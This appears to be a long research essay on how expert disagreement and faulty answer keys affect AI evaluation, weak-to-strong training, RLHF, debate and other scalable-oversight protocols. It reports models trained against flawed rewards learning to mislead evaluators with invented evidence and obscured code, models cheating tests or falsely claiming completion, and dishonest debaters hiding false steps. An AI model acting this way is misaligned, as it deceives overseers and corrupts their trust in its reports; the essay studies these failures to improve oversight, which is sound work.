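A researcher with three experts couldn't tell these columns apart, even from how often all three agree, because they all agree on 62.5% of items in every column. With five experts, all five would agree on 45%, 46% and 53% of items. A test of reasonable size could identify the coin-tossers from these rates, but separating 45% from 46% would take thousands of items, so the difference between a key that is 97.5% accurate and one that is 86.8% accurate would go unnoticed.

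A majority vote can even be less accurate than the average expert. If three experts are all right on 62.5% of items, and only the lone dissenter is right on each remaining item, the experts' average accuracy is 75% but the majority is right only 62.5% of the time. Something like this happens when one specialist in three spots a tiny sign of eye disease that the others overlook.

There is some evidence that disagreement concentrates on certain items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three PhD students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All of them followed the same written instructions, and the students did not discuss difficult cases. The models disagreed more with the students and with one another on the texts that the students had disagreed about.

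Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous texts and instructions, and they found that clearer instructions raised agreement. Their data can't show who was right on the disputed texts, or whether anyone was. But if a test's disputes cluster on a minority of items in this way, the independence formula will overestimate how much a vote adds.

### Is agreement an upper bound?

Researchers have often treated agreement between people as the highest score a machine could reach. Rein's proposal for reading GPQA scores is a version of this idea. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) explicitly hypothesized that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance, and compared the two across 13 languages. The later, conference version of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* describes the idea as a heuristic that many papers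 state without proof.

A system can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. Suppose 80% of experts would label a particular scan "cancer" and 20% would label it "harmless". Two experts chosen at random give the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A system that always labels this scan "cancer" matches a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time. It does better than a second expert would because it never gives the less common label.

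Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labelled items at random, with a probability that depended on a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of a training set of 1,000 items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on the 1,000 items then predicted the test labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

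A more realistic version of the simulation gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how consistent their labels were, hid from the model a second number that the annotators used, and made the model's answers noisy. The model beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of 54 combinations of these conditions. Differences between the annotators increased its advantage, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. In all eight failures the model lacked the second number, and in seven of them its answers were also noisy.

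Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that scored above the agreement between annotators. They suggest that people kept believing in a ceiling because older models usually lacked much of what annotators used. Those models therefore scored below human agreement, and they did worse where agreement was lower, so agreement appeared to limit their performance.

The simulation shows that annotators' agreement with each other is not a strict upper bound on a model's agreement with them, since one valid counterexample is enough to disprove such a bound. But the simulation has only annotators' labels, with no true answers to compare them to. A model that agrees with annotators better than they agree with each other has learned what they tend to say, which may be false.

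Specialists classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal, and earlier studies cited in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that they agree on 82–88% of recordings. The paper's models beat this range on one dataset, which the paper attributes to a single team having labelled all of it, so that a model could learn that team's judgement. On another dataset, where, according to the paper, the usual limit should apply, the models only approached the top of the range. A score above human agreement can therefore mean that the system has learned one team's habits.

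Disagreement still limits scores, though the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) considers cases where the labels are only 60% certain. Any classifier then has an expected accuracy of about 60%, and the chance of scoring over 80% on 100 or more cases is close to zero. This is consistent with the simulations. If experts choose the more popular label 60% of the time, two of them agree on 52% of cases, the best possible system matches one of them on 60%, and guessing matches on 50%. Because the best possible system beats guessing by only ten points, the paper concludes that such a test may be unable to distinguish experts from non-experts.

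A panel would raise this limit slowly. The majority of three such experts gives the more popular label 65% of the time, and it takes 25 experts to reach 85%. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the more popular label may be wrong.

### Can agreement show that a system is better than people?

Xu and colleagues use their upper limit on human accuracy to argue that some systems have become more accurate than people. They score a system against the annotators' combined labels and treat that score as a lower limit on the system's true accuracy. If this lower limit is above the upper limit for people, the system must be more accurate than the average annotator.

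One example is SNLI, a set of 10,000 test items in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average annotator could be at most 90.4% accurate. A model called SemBERT matched the combined labels on 91.9% of the items, and the method gave 99.99% confidence that it was better than the average annotator. No model passed the same test on a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment. The best score there was 59.1%, below even the less cautious version of the human limit, which was 66.0%.

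The argument assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. If it isn't, its score can be higher than its true accuracy, as with the 80% system that scored 90%. The 99.99% figure accounts only for the possibility that the sample of questions was unrepresentative, not for the possibility that this assumption is false.

Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on two artificial tasks with known answers, in which people and models had to find the most common colour or shape in a picture. The assumption held for both. It came closest to failing with a weak model on the shape task, which was right on 58% of the pictures that the annotators' combined answer got wrong. But the models had trained on other computer-generated pictures, so they couldn't have learned these annotators' mistakes the way a model trained on human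 labels could. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few labels known to be true and checking the assumption on them, which is good advice but hard to follow when experts are the only source of answers.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) uses a different upper bound in comparing language models with human raters on 20 datasets. Where several people had rated each item, the researchers repeatedly drew single raters' answers at random, measured how well these matched the combined answers of all the raters, and used the average as an estimated upper bound for the models. Most models fell well short of it. But on ratings of computer-generated recipes, GPT-4o's correlation with the combined ratings was 0.78, above the estimated upper bound of 0.65.

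A system can validly score above this bound, because the bound measures how well a typical individual matches the group. In the example of three experts with 75% agreement and independent errors, each expert matches the majority on 87.5% of items, partly because their own vote counts toward it. A system that is always right matches the majority on 94.2%. A system that scores above the bound is closer to the group's view than a typical member is. Bavaresco and colleagues caution that people and models may appear to agree because they have similar biases.

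### When models agree more than people do

Recent comparisons often favour AI judges over people by a large margin, but much of that margin can come from measuring the two against different things. In *SciFigQual-Bench*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected quality ratings from 1 to 10 for 1,200 figures in computer science papers. The best AI judge came within one point of the average human rating on 93.4% of figures, while two human raters came within one point of each other on only 71.5%.

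An average varies less than a single rating, so it is easier to predict. The ratings also clustered around 8, and a program that gave every figure 8.13 would have come within a point of the average rating 87.9% of the time. Deng and colleagues say that the two percentages measure different things, and they warn against reading the result as superhuman performance on captions, where human raters disagreed most.

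The same effect appears in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), which studies AI systems that write a plan before drawing a picture. Four people and an AI judge rated how well 168 pictures matched a description. The judge agreed with the majority of the four at a kappa of 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. Against each person separately, the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average between two people was 0.53, so on this comparison the judge was about as good as a fifth person.

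An agreement figure averaged over all the pictures had also hidden an error in the comparison the researchers cared about. In a further check, two people rated pictures that the system had drawn from different kinds of text for the same 40 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the AI judge scored pictures drawn from a short correct description 0.38 points higher than those drawn from the system's own long plan. The two people found a difference of only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. The judge apparently favoured one kind of picture, and the earlier test of bias had been too weak to detect this. The researchers withdrew their claim that the short description was better.

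Agreement between AI judges is even harder to interpret. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) checked whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions that AI systems and simpler programs had generated from older literature. Two people and five AI models independently labelled 90 items. The two people agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, and the models agreed with one of them, a professional annotator, at 0.17 to 0.26. The most advanced models agreed with one another at 0.60. Mao estimates that testing the judges only against each other would overstate their reliability about threefold.

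One explanation is that the models were accurate and the people careless. The formulas allow a rough check. If errors are independent and both errors and labels are evenly spread, two raters who each know the answer on a share s of items and guess on the rest have a kappa of s². The people's kappa of 0.17 then gives s = 0.41, and the models' 0.60 gives s = 0.77. With four possible outcomes, the people would be right 56% of the time and the models 83%.

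But on those assumptions, a model and a person should agree at 0.41 × 0.77 = 0.32, and the observed range was 0.17 to 0.26. The models may have shared some mistakes that the people didn't make, which would raise the models' agreement with each other but not with the people. With 90 items and two people, the shortfall could also be due to chance, or the professional annotator could have been the less reliable of the two. Mao blames the definitions of the outcomes, which two careful people could not apply consistently. In that case, some of the 90 items may have no single right answer, and none of these formulas can be used to calculate the models' accuracy from their agreement.

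## Can a model trained on flawed expert labels become more accurate than the experts?

A wrong label in a training set can do less harm than a wrong entry in an answer key, which causes every correct answer to that question to be marked wrong. A model fits thousands of labels at once, so the right ones may outweigh the wrong ones. This depends mainly on whether the experts' mistakes follow a pattern.

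### Random errors

Suppose radiologists label lung nodules "cancerous" or "harmless", and each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, whatever the nodule looks like. If 1,000 nodules look alike and are all cancerous, the radiologists will label about 750 of them correctly. A model that learns the most frequent label for nodules of this kind will label all 1,000 correctly.

It doesn't take many labels for the right answer to win:

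| Labelled nodules of one kind | Chance that the most frequent label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 15 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.3% |

The arithmetic is the same as for a panel vote, but the extra votes come from similar scans instead of extra radiologists.

This also works when the scan doesn't settle the matter. Suppose 60% of the nodules of some kind are cancerous, so that "cancerous" is the best guess. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the share labelled "cancerous" is:

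0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

That is below 60% but still above 50%. The most frequent label remains the best guess at any constant error rate below 50%.

The error rate has to be the same for both answers, though. If radiologists, like the retina specialists in Krause's study, missed a quarter of the disease but had a false-alarm rate of only 1%, they would call 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 45.4% of these nodules cancerous. The model would learn to label the nodules harmless even though 60% are cancerous, and more scans wouldn't help.

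### Errors with a pattern

Now suppose there are four equally common kinds of nodule. The radiologists are always right about three of them. The fourth kind looks hazy and is always cancerous, but they have all learned to call it harmless. Their labels are 75% accurate, as before. But every hazy nodule in the training data has the wrong label, so a model that learns from the labels alone will be wrong about all of them too, and more data will only make it more confident.

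A model can even end up less accurate than the people who taught it. If the radiologists are wrong about 60% of the hazy nodules instead of all of them, their labels are 85% accurate. The most frequent label for a hazy nodule is still wrong, so the model gets the whole group wrong:

| Radiologists' errors | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of a model that learns the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|
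| 25% of every kind, at random | 75% | nearly 100% |
| All hazy nodules | 75% | 75% |
| 60% of hazy nodules | 85% | 75% |

A developer who chose among these training sets by label accuracy would pick the third, which produces a much worse model than the first.

Burns and colleagues compared a supervisor's mistakes with random errors in their work on weak-to-strong training. The supervisor was a simple classifier trained on some of the numerical features that a language model had computed for a set of science questions. The student, a classifier trained on the supervisor's labels, could use all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it ended up little more accurate than the supervisor. They then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping correct answers until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became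 substantially more accurate than the labels were.

In another test, the researchers made the supervisor's mistakes as easy to copy as possible by adding its opinion to each question, such as "I think this is correct". The students recovered only 0.002 of the performance gap on average, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

### What a strong model already knows

A model can avoid the radiologists' mistake about hazy nodules only if it has another source of information. In weak-to-strong training, that source is what the strong model learned before training on the labels.

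An experiment with photographs shows the effect without any language model. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs from the ImageNet dataset. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The student was a newer system that had learned to represent images without any labels. After training on AlexNet's labels it was right 64.2% of the time, and after training on the true labels, 74.9%. The performance gap recovered was therefore:

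(64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 0.415

So a model can become more accurate than its only teacher, even when the teacher's errors aren't random.

The main experiments, in 2023, used models from the GPT-4 family. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but they usually recovered less of the gap outside the language tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it, although the figure could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several ChatGPT responses people would prefer, the task closest to how developers use human judgement.

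The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it required the true labels. The extra training term that encouraged confident predictions reduced this copying.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because people supervising very capable systems may make different errors from those of a small model. Human errors may be easier to copy, since language models learn from human writing and are good at predicting what people will say, but nothing in their earlier training taught them to predict a small model's mistakes. This concern applies especially to errors that experts share. A misconception common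 among chemists probably also appears in the textbooks and articles a model was trained on, in which case the model's earlier knowledge would support the wrong label instead of correcting it.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes the conditions for success more precise. It derives upper and lower limits on the student's error, and traces the main limitations to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Training also has to stop before the student overfits to the weak labels. For tasks where the output is a number or a distribution, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement doesn't show that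 the student is better, because it may differ from its teacher by being wrong.

By 2026, AI agents had begun to work on this problem. Bowkis and colleagues describe agents that try to raise a measure called "performance gap recovered". They expect agents to eventually invent such measures too, and warn that any flaw in a measure an agent invents would spread to all the research that optimises it.

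### Training on easier questions

Another way to avoid flawed labels on hard questions is to train only on easy ones, where experts seldom make mistakes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on four public datasets, with questions that ranged from third-grade science to college-level physics and chemistry. They compared three scores on the hard questions: after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training on the task. From these they calculated the supervision gap recovered:

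(score after easy training − score without training) ÷ (score after hard training − score without training)

If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, the measure is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. It resembles the performance gap recovered, but its baseline is the untrained strong model instead of the weak supervisor. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because a strong model can already be much better without training on the task than a weak model is with it.

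Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. In some experiments, the training consisted of ten easy questions with their answers, placed in the prompt. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, because they doubt that ten questions could teach it college physics. They think easy examples do this about as well as hard ones.

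They also tested the effect of worse labels on hard questions, assuming that college-level science questions had twice the label error rate of high-school ones. They measured accuracy on correctly labelled college questions. Once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, the high-school questions were the better training data. Error rates that high are realistic for very hard questions, since GPQA's expert validators chose a different answer from the writer's 35% of the time.

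This test varied how many labels were wrong, but real experts' errors on college questions may also follow a pattern. If so, labels on hard questions would harm the model more than the test suggests, and the case for training on easy questions would be stronger.

The benefit shrank when the easy questions were much easier than the test. Prompting with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, while prompting with third-grade examples recovered 57%. Burns and colleagues' chess results were less encouraging. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without that training, and sometimes slightly worse.

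Researchers could measure all this only because they had reliable answers to the hard questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that the models had already seen some of the test questions. Bowkis and colleagues raise the labelling problem more broadly for AI systems that do research. If nobody can evaluate the hard task, nobody can directly check whether training on an easier one has carried over to it. They conclude that researchers must either learn to predict how training generalises or find better ways to evaluate the hard task.

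Easy cases may not help a model answer some disputed questions. Radiologists agree that some nodules need a biopsy and others don't. A model could learn all of these cases and still have little guidance on a nine-millimetre nodule in between, where the answer depends on how much risk to accept.

### Training against a judge

In the experiments so far, the labels were fixed before training began. In RLHF, the judge rates the model's own answers, so the answers the model gives determine which of the judge's weaknesses affect training.

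Suppose a judge approves 10% of a model's wrong answers. If these approvals are random, training won't favour any type of wrong answer over another. But suppose the judge approves every wrong answer that quotes an invented statistic and no others, and 10% of the model's wrong answers initially quote one. Training will then favour invented statistics, and the share of wrong answers that the judge approves could rise from 10% to nearly 100%, even though the judge's standards haven't changed.

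Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something like this with real people. Their two tasks were answering two-choice questions about long passages and writing short programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, which imitate human ratings. One was trained on judgements of arguments about similar questions, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest available tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

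People then judged the models' outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for a reading question, with access to the passage, and 10 minutes for a program:

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
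| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the first row, people choosing between two answers were wrong more often than right. Labels help a model become more accurate than the people who label its data only while those people are wrong less than half the time, and here training had raised their error rate above that. More judgements of this kind would tend to confirm the model's mistakes.

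When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators weren't being lazy either, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from after training.

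The models had become better at presenting wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a handful of tests. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the evaluators had never shown those tests to the model.

The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, but not specialists with unlimited time, and the models were small by today's standards. Wen and colleagues didn't test more capable judges. Experts with a day per question would presumably catch more of the errors, though extra time might not reveal a false belief they all shared.

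The later experiments on mathematics by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found the same problem with an AI judge. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' figures from 2026 on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models therefore still fake success, but the figures don't measure whether people believe them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently easy to catch. They expect training on human approval to remove only the errors that reviewers notice.

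### When experts dispute the parts

Debate could help by giving the judge a smaller question, which the judge is less likely to get wrong. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, experts may dispute some of the smaller questions too.

One of their examples comes from assessing whether a new AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Researchers sometimes study this by training a model to misbehave and experimenting on it. Someone then has to decide how much the experiment reveals about the new system. Breaking the assessment into parts has isolated this question but hasn't answered it, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

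Decomposing a question may not help even when each part is easier to judge than the whole, which is the condition Bowkis and colleagues give. Suppose an expert judges a whole question correctly 70% of the time, and each of its ten parts 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and the conclusion needs all ten parts to be right, the expert will get them all right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

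Debate avoids this problem because the judge rules on only the disputed part. But a dishonest debater can choose where to put the false step. If judges are right 99% of the time on nine parts and 40% of the time on the tenth, their average accuracy is 93%, but a debater who puts the false step in the tenth part will still win 60% of the time. The result therefore depends on how well the judge handles the worst part that a debater can reach, which may well be one where experts share a mistake.

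Combining the parts raises a second difficulty. Ten experiments may all seem to show that a system is safe, but they can all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current protocols have no satisfactory way to account for this, and that treating such results as independent makes the final assessment overconfident.

### How debate theory models the judge

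In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a mathematical account of debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions and is much simpler than a real expert. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same yes or no to the same question. The first debater writes out every step of a long argument, the second points to a supposed mistake, and the judge consults the oracle only about that step. The number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the argument is.

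A second version allows for disagreement by having the oracle answer "yes" with some fixed probability, where each answer is an independent random draw. The first debater has to state that probability at each step. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and the first rejects a study, claiming that 75% of people would call its method clearly flawed. If the second debater objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and the first debater wins if the share who agree that the method is clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

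Expert disagreement fits this model fairly well. If specialists split 60 to 40 on whether to do a biopsy, the honest debater reports the split and doesn't have to say which side is right. But the result depends on which specialist the judge asks, and asking the same one repeatedly wouldn't give independent answers.

The proof also requires that if each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than K times that amount. Some ordinary procedures are very sensitive to such changes. For example, a plan that must pass 100 independent checks succeeds 90% of the time if it passes each with probability 99.9%, but only 37% of the time if it passes each with probability 99%. Lowering each probability by 0.9 points lowers the plan's chance of success by 54 points, so K is at least about 60.

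With the constants in the published protocol, a single challenge would take about 20 million judgements even when K is 1, and the number grows with the square of K. Proofs like this often use much larger constants than a practical version would need, and a computer-checked version of this one has different constants. But because of the dependence on K, checking a plan with many fragile steps still takes many judgements.

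Shared errors are a more serious problem because the protocol passes them on to the final answer. The theorems still hold, but they guarantee only that an honest debater can show what human judgement would conclude, not that this conclusion is true. Suppose someone had asked nineteenth-century physicists whether light needs a medium to travel through, and 95% had said yes. A debater who stated 95% would win. Asking more physicists would give a better estimate of that percentage but would not correct the mistake.

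Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise that human judgement is fallible, and say the random version only partly deals with this. They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. They suggest that the errors might fall on a random subset of questions, or anywhere as long as there aren't too many. Shared expert errors are more like the second case, because they cluster around particular topics and a dishonest debater can steer an argument towards them.

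Later work addresses a different weakness, which researchers call an obfuscated argument: a debater splits a false claim into many parts, only one of which is false, and neither side can find it. For example, someone who claims that a huge number is prime can split the claim into thousands of smaller ones, each saying that the number has no factor in a certain range. If the number is the product of two large primes, finding a false claim means finding a factor, which may be practically impossible.

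*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to reduce the problem by having the second debater estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than pick out the false one. If one part in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, an honest opponent can give each a 99% chance of being true. This helps when nobody can find the flaw, but not when experts share an error, because the judge will still see nothing wrong even if the opponent points to the flaw.

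*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and studies how a single system could prove its answer to a judge. The computations it considers still query an oracle, so if experts supply the oracle's answers, their shared mistakes would affect this kind of proof too.

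## What does a faulty answer key do to a test of a weak-judge protocol?

In the standard test of a weak-judge protocol, a weak judge answers questions after hearing from stronger systems, and researchers count how many of its answers match an answer key. Where the key is wrong, a protocol earns a point for leading the judge to the key's mistake but not for leading the judge to the truth.

### Sandwiching

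Early designs gave human experts a larger role. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching, in which experts check what non-experts get out of a model. One of her examples was health advice. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had learned from far more medical text than an ordinary person ever reads, but it often wrote like a random internet user. People without medical training would have to find a way to get its best advice.

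Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts should have no part in the training. She also asked how anyone could check a model better than every human at a task. She started by assuming that techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments had a good chance of continuing to work. If people rely on this assumption, a mistake in those experiments could leave them using the wrong technique when they can no longer check it.

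Even if people mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice, as another commenter on Cotra's post wrote, they can still disagree about whether a particular answer meets them. The HealthBench physicians split on 22.5% of cases while applying the same written criteria.

In 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported a simplified version of the experiment that used existing labels in place of the experts. Five people answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it, all from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The researchers excluded one participant who did unusually well alone. The other four averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the chatbot. The chatbot's best score on its own was 65.6%.

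In this experiment, the researchers used the key to mark the final answers and also showed participants its answer after each question, so that they could learn which strategies worked. If an entry were wrong, participants would have learned to distrust the chatbot when it was right.

Errors in the key can also make people look overconfident. The researchers combined the four participants' answers by a vote weighted by confidence. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers matched the key, leaving about 16 mismatches. The participants had sometimes believed the chatbot's false claims, but if 5% of the key's answers were wrong and the participants were right about those questions, errors in the key would account for about four of the 16 mismatches.

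### Tests without people

In their 2024 experiments with weak AI judges, Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave every question two possible answers. When a question originally had more than two, they kept the correct answer and a random wrong one.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The comparison matters in practice because someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. But Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline, since the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. The evidence for debate would be stronger if it clearly beat a judge who answers without help.

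Debate helped on tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. It helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant with GPT-3.5 as judge (p = 0.037) but not with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

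### How much a gap shrinks

Errors in the key make small differences like these harder to detect. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the key is 80% accurate, and its errors are independent of the judge's. By the score formula, a judge who is right with probability p matches the key with probability:

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If an answer key for two-choice questions is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the judge's, a judge who is right 65% of the time after a debate and 55% after a consultancy will score 59% and 53%. The true gap of 10 points appears as 6. In general, a key with accuracy q shrinks the gap to 2q − 1 times its true size.

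The number of questions needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so this test needs about (10 ÷ 6)² = 2.8 times as many as it would with a perfect key. Researchers who use separate questions for each protocol would need about 370 per protocol with a perfect key and 1,070 with this one to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The increase is slightly more than 2.8 times because scores closer to 50% vary a little more. Using the same questions for both protocols usually reduces both numbers.

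A faulty key doesn't lower the score of a judge who believes whatever a consultant says. If the consultant defends each of the two answers once, that judge matches the key exactly half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

The measured gap shrinks less when a four-option question is cut down to two. If the key is wrong and one of the other three options is right, the option drawn at random to oppose the key's answer will be the right one only a third of the time. In the other two-thirds of these cases, both debaters defend wrong answers. If the judge is then equally likely to pick either one under both protocols, the 10-point gap appears as 7.3 points, because 0.8 − 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.733.

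Debate did little for judges who had the same information as the debaters. This also suggests, as a rough check, that errors in GPQA's key did not hide a large benefit there. GPQA was one of five text datasets in that comparison. If its key were only 80% accurate and the other four keys were perfect, the average advantage of debate would shrink by about 5%.

### Performance gap recovered

One common measure isn't affected by independent errors in a test's key. In the earlier example, scores of 60% for the weak supervisor, 70% for the strong model trained on its labels and 80% for the one trained on ground truth gave a performance gap recovered of 0.5. If the test has two-answer questions and an 80% accurate key, the scores become 56%, 62% and 68%:

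(62 − 56) ÷ (68 − 56) = 0.5

Every score is still 0.2 + 0.6p, so the subtractions cancel the 0.2 and the division cancels the 0.6. The measure becomes less precise, though, because random variation matters more when the whole gap is 12 points instead of 20.

Shared errors are different. Researchers often train the third model on labels from the same source as the test key, so it can learn the mistakes in the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the questions because of a common misconception, and the model trained on expert labels has learned it completely:

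| | Weak supervisor | Strong model, weak labels | Strong model, expert labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on sound questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | |
| Right on faulty questions | 50% | 70% | 0% | |
| True accuracy | 59% | 70% | 72% | 0.85 |
| Score against the key | 59% | 66% | 82% | 0.30 |

In this example, weak labels are almost as useful as expert labels, but the researchers would conclude that the weak labels recover less than a third of the gap.

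### How the worse protocol can win

Shared errors can also reverse the ranking of two protocols. Suppose a test has 100 two-answer questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them, again because of common misconceptions. In a debate, one debater usually explains why the common belief is wrong. In a consultancy, the judge usually ends up accepting it:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 sound questions | 64 | 60 |
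| Right on the 20 faulty questions | 14 | 4 |
| Right in total | 78 | 64 |
| Matches with the key | 70 | 76 |

Debate gets 14 more questions right but scores 6 points lower against the faulty answer key. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The ranking reverses here because debate leads by 10 on the faulty questions and by only 4 on the sound ones. If its lead were the same percentage on both kinds of question, the ranking would reverse only if the key were wrong more than half the time. At realistic error rates, a reversal therefore requires the protocols to differ much more on the misconceptions than on other questions. They could, since a misconception is the kind of mistake an opponent might expose. But if both debaters have learned the misconception too, neither will expose it, and debate will not have this larger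 lead.

Tests of image classifiers provide some evidence that a faulty answer key can reverse rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on photographs from ImageNet. On the photographs whose labels the researchers had corrected, the ranking changed drastically. Lower-capacity models tended to beat higher-capacity ones, possibly because the higher-capacity models had learned more of the labellers' mistakes.

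But these photographs were a small part of the test. When the researchers removed the wrongly labelled ones, the models' ranking on one standard measure, which allows five guesses, stayed the same. HLE-Verified's corrections also left the order of the models in its main comparison unchanged. Faulty questions are more likely to distort the results when they make up a large share of a test, which can happen when researchers select questions by how models answer them.

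### Disagreement resolution compared with debate

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected questions this way to compare debate with a more cooperative protocol. Their questions came from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and SuperGPQA, a larger collection covering 285 graduate-level disciplines.

In the protocol, two strong models called consultants answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict and identifies the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues until they agree or have taken five turns, and then a weak judge decides. In the debate version, the same models must defend their original answers for all five rounds.

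One question asked which of five numbers is an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. GPT-4o first answered 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7. Claude could show that (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, which anyone can check. Most graduate-level questions can't be checked this quickly, so researchers have to trust the answer key.

The experiment used two pairs of consultants and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These are the average scores over both judges and all three sources of questions:

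| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultancies | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question source. But if the judge had known which consultant was stronger, accepting that consultant's first answer would have done slightly better on average.

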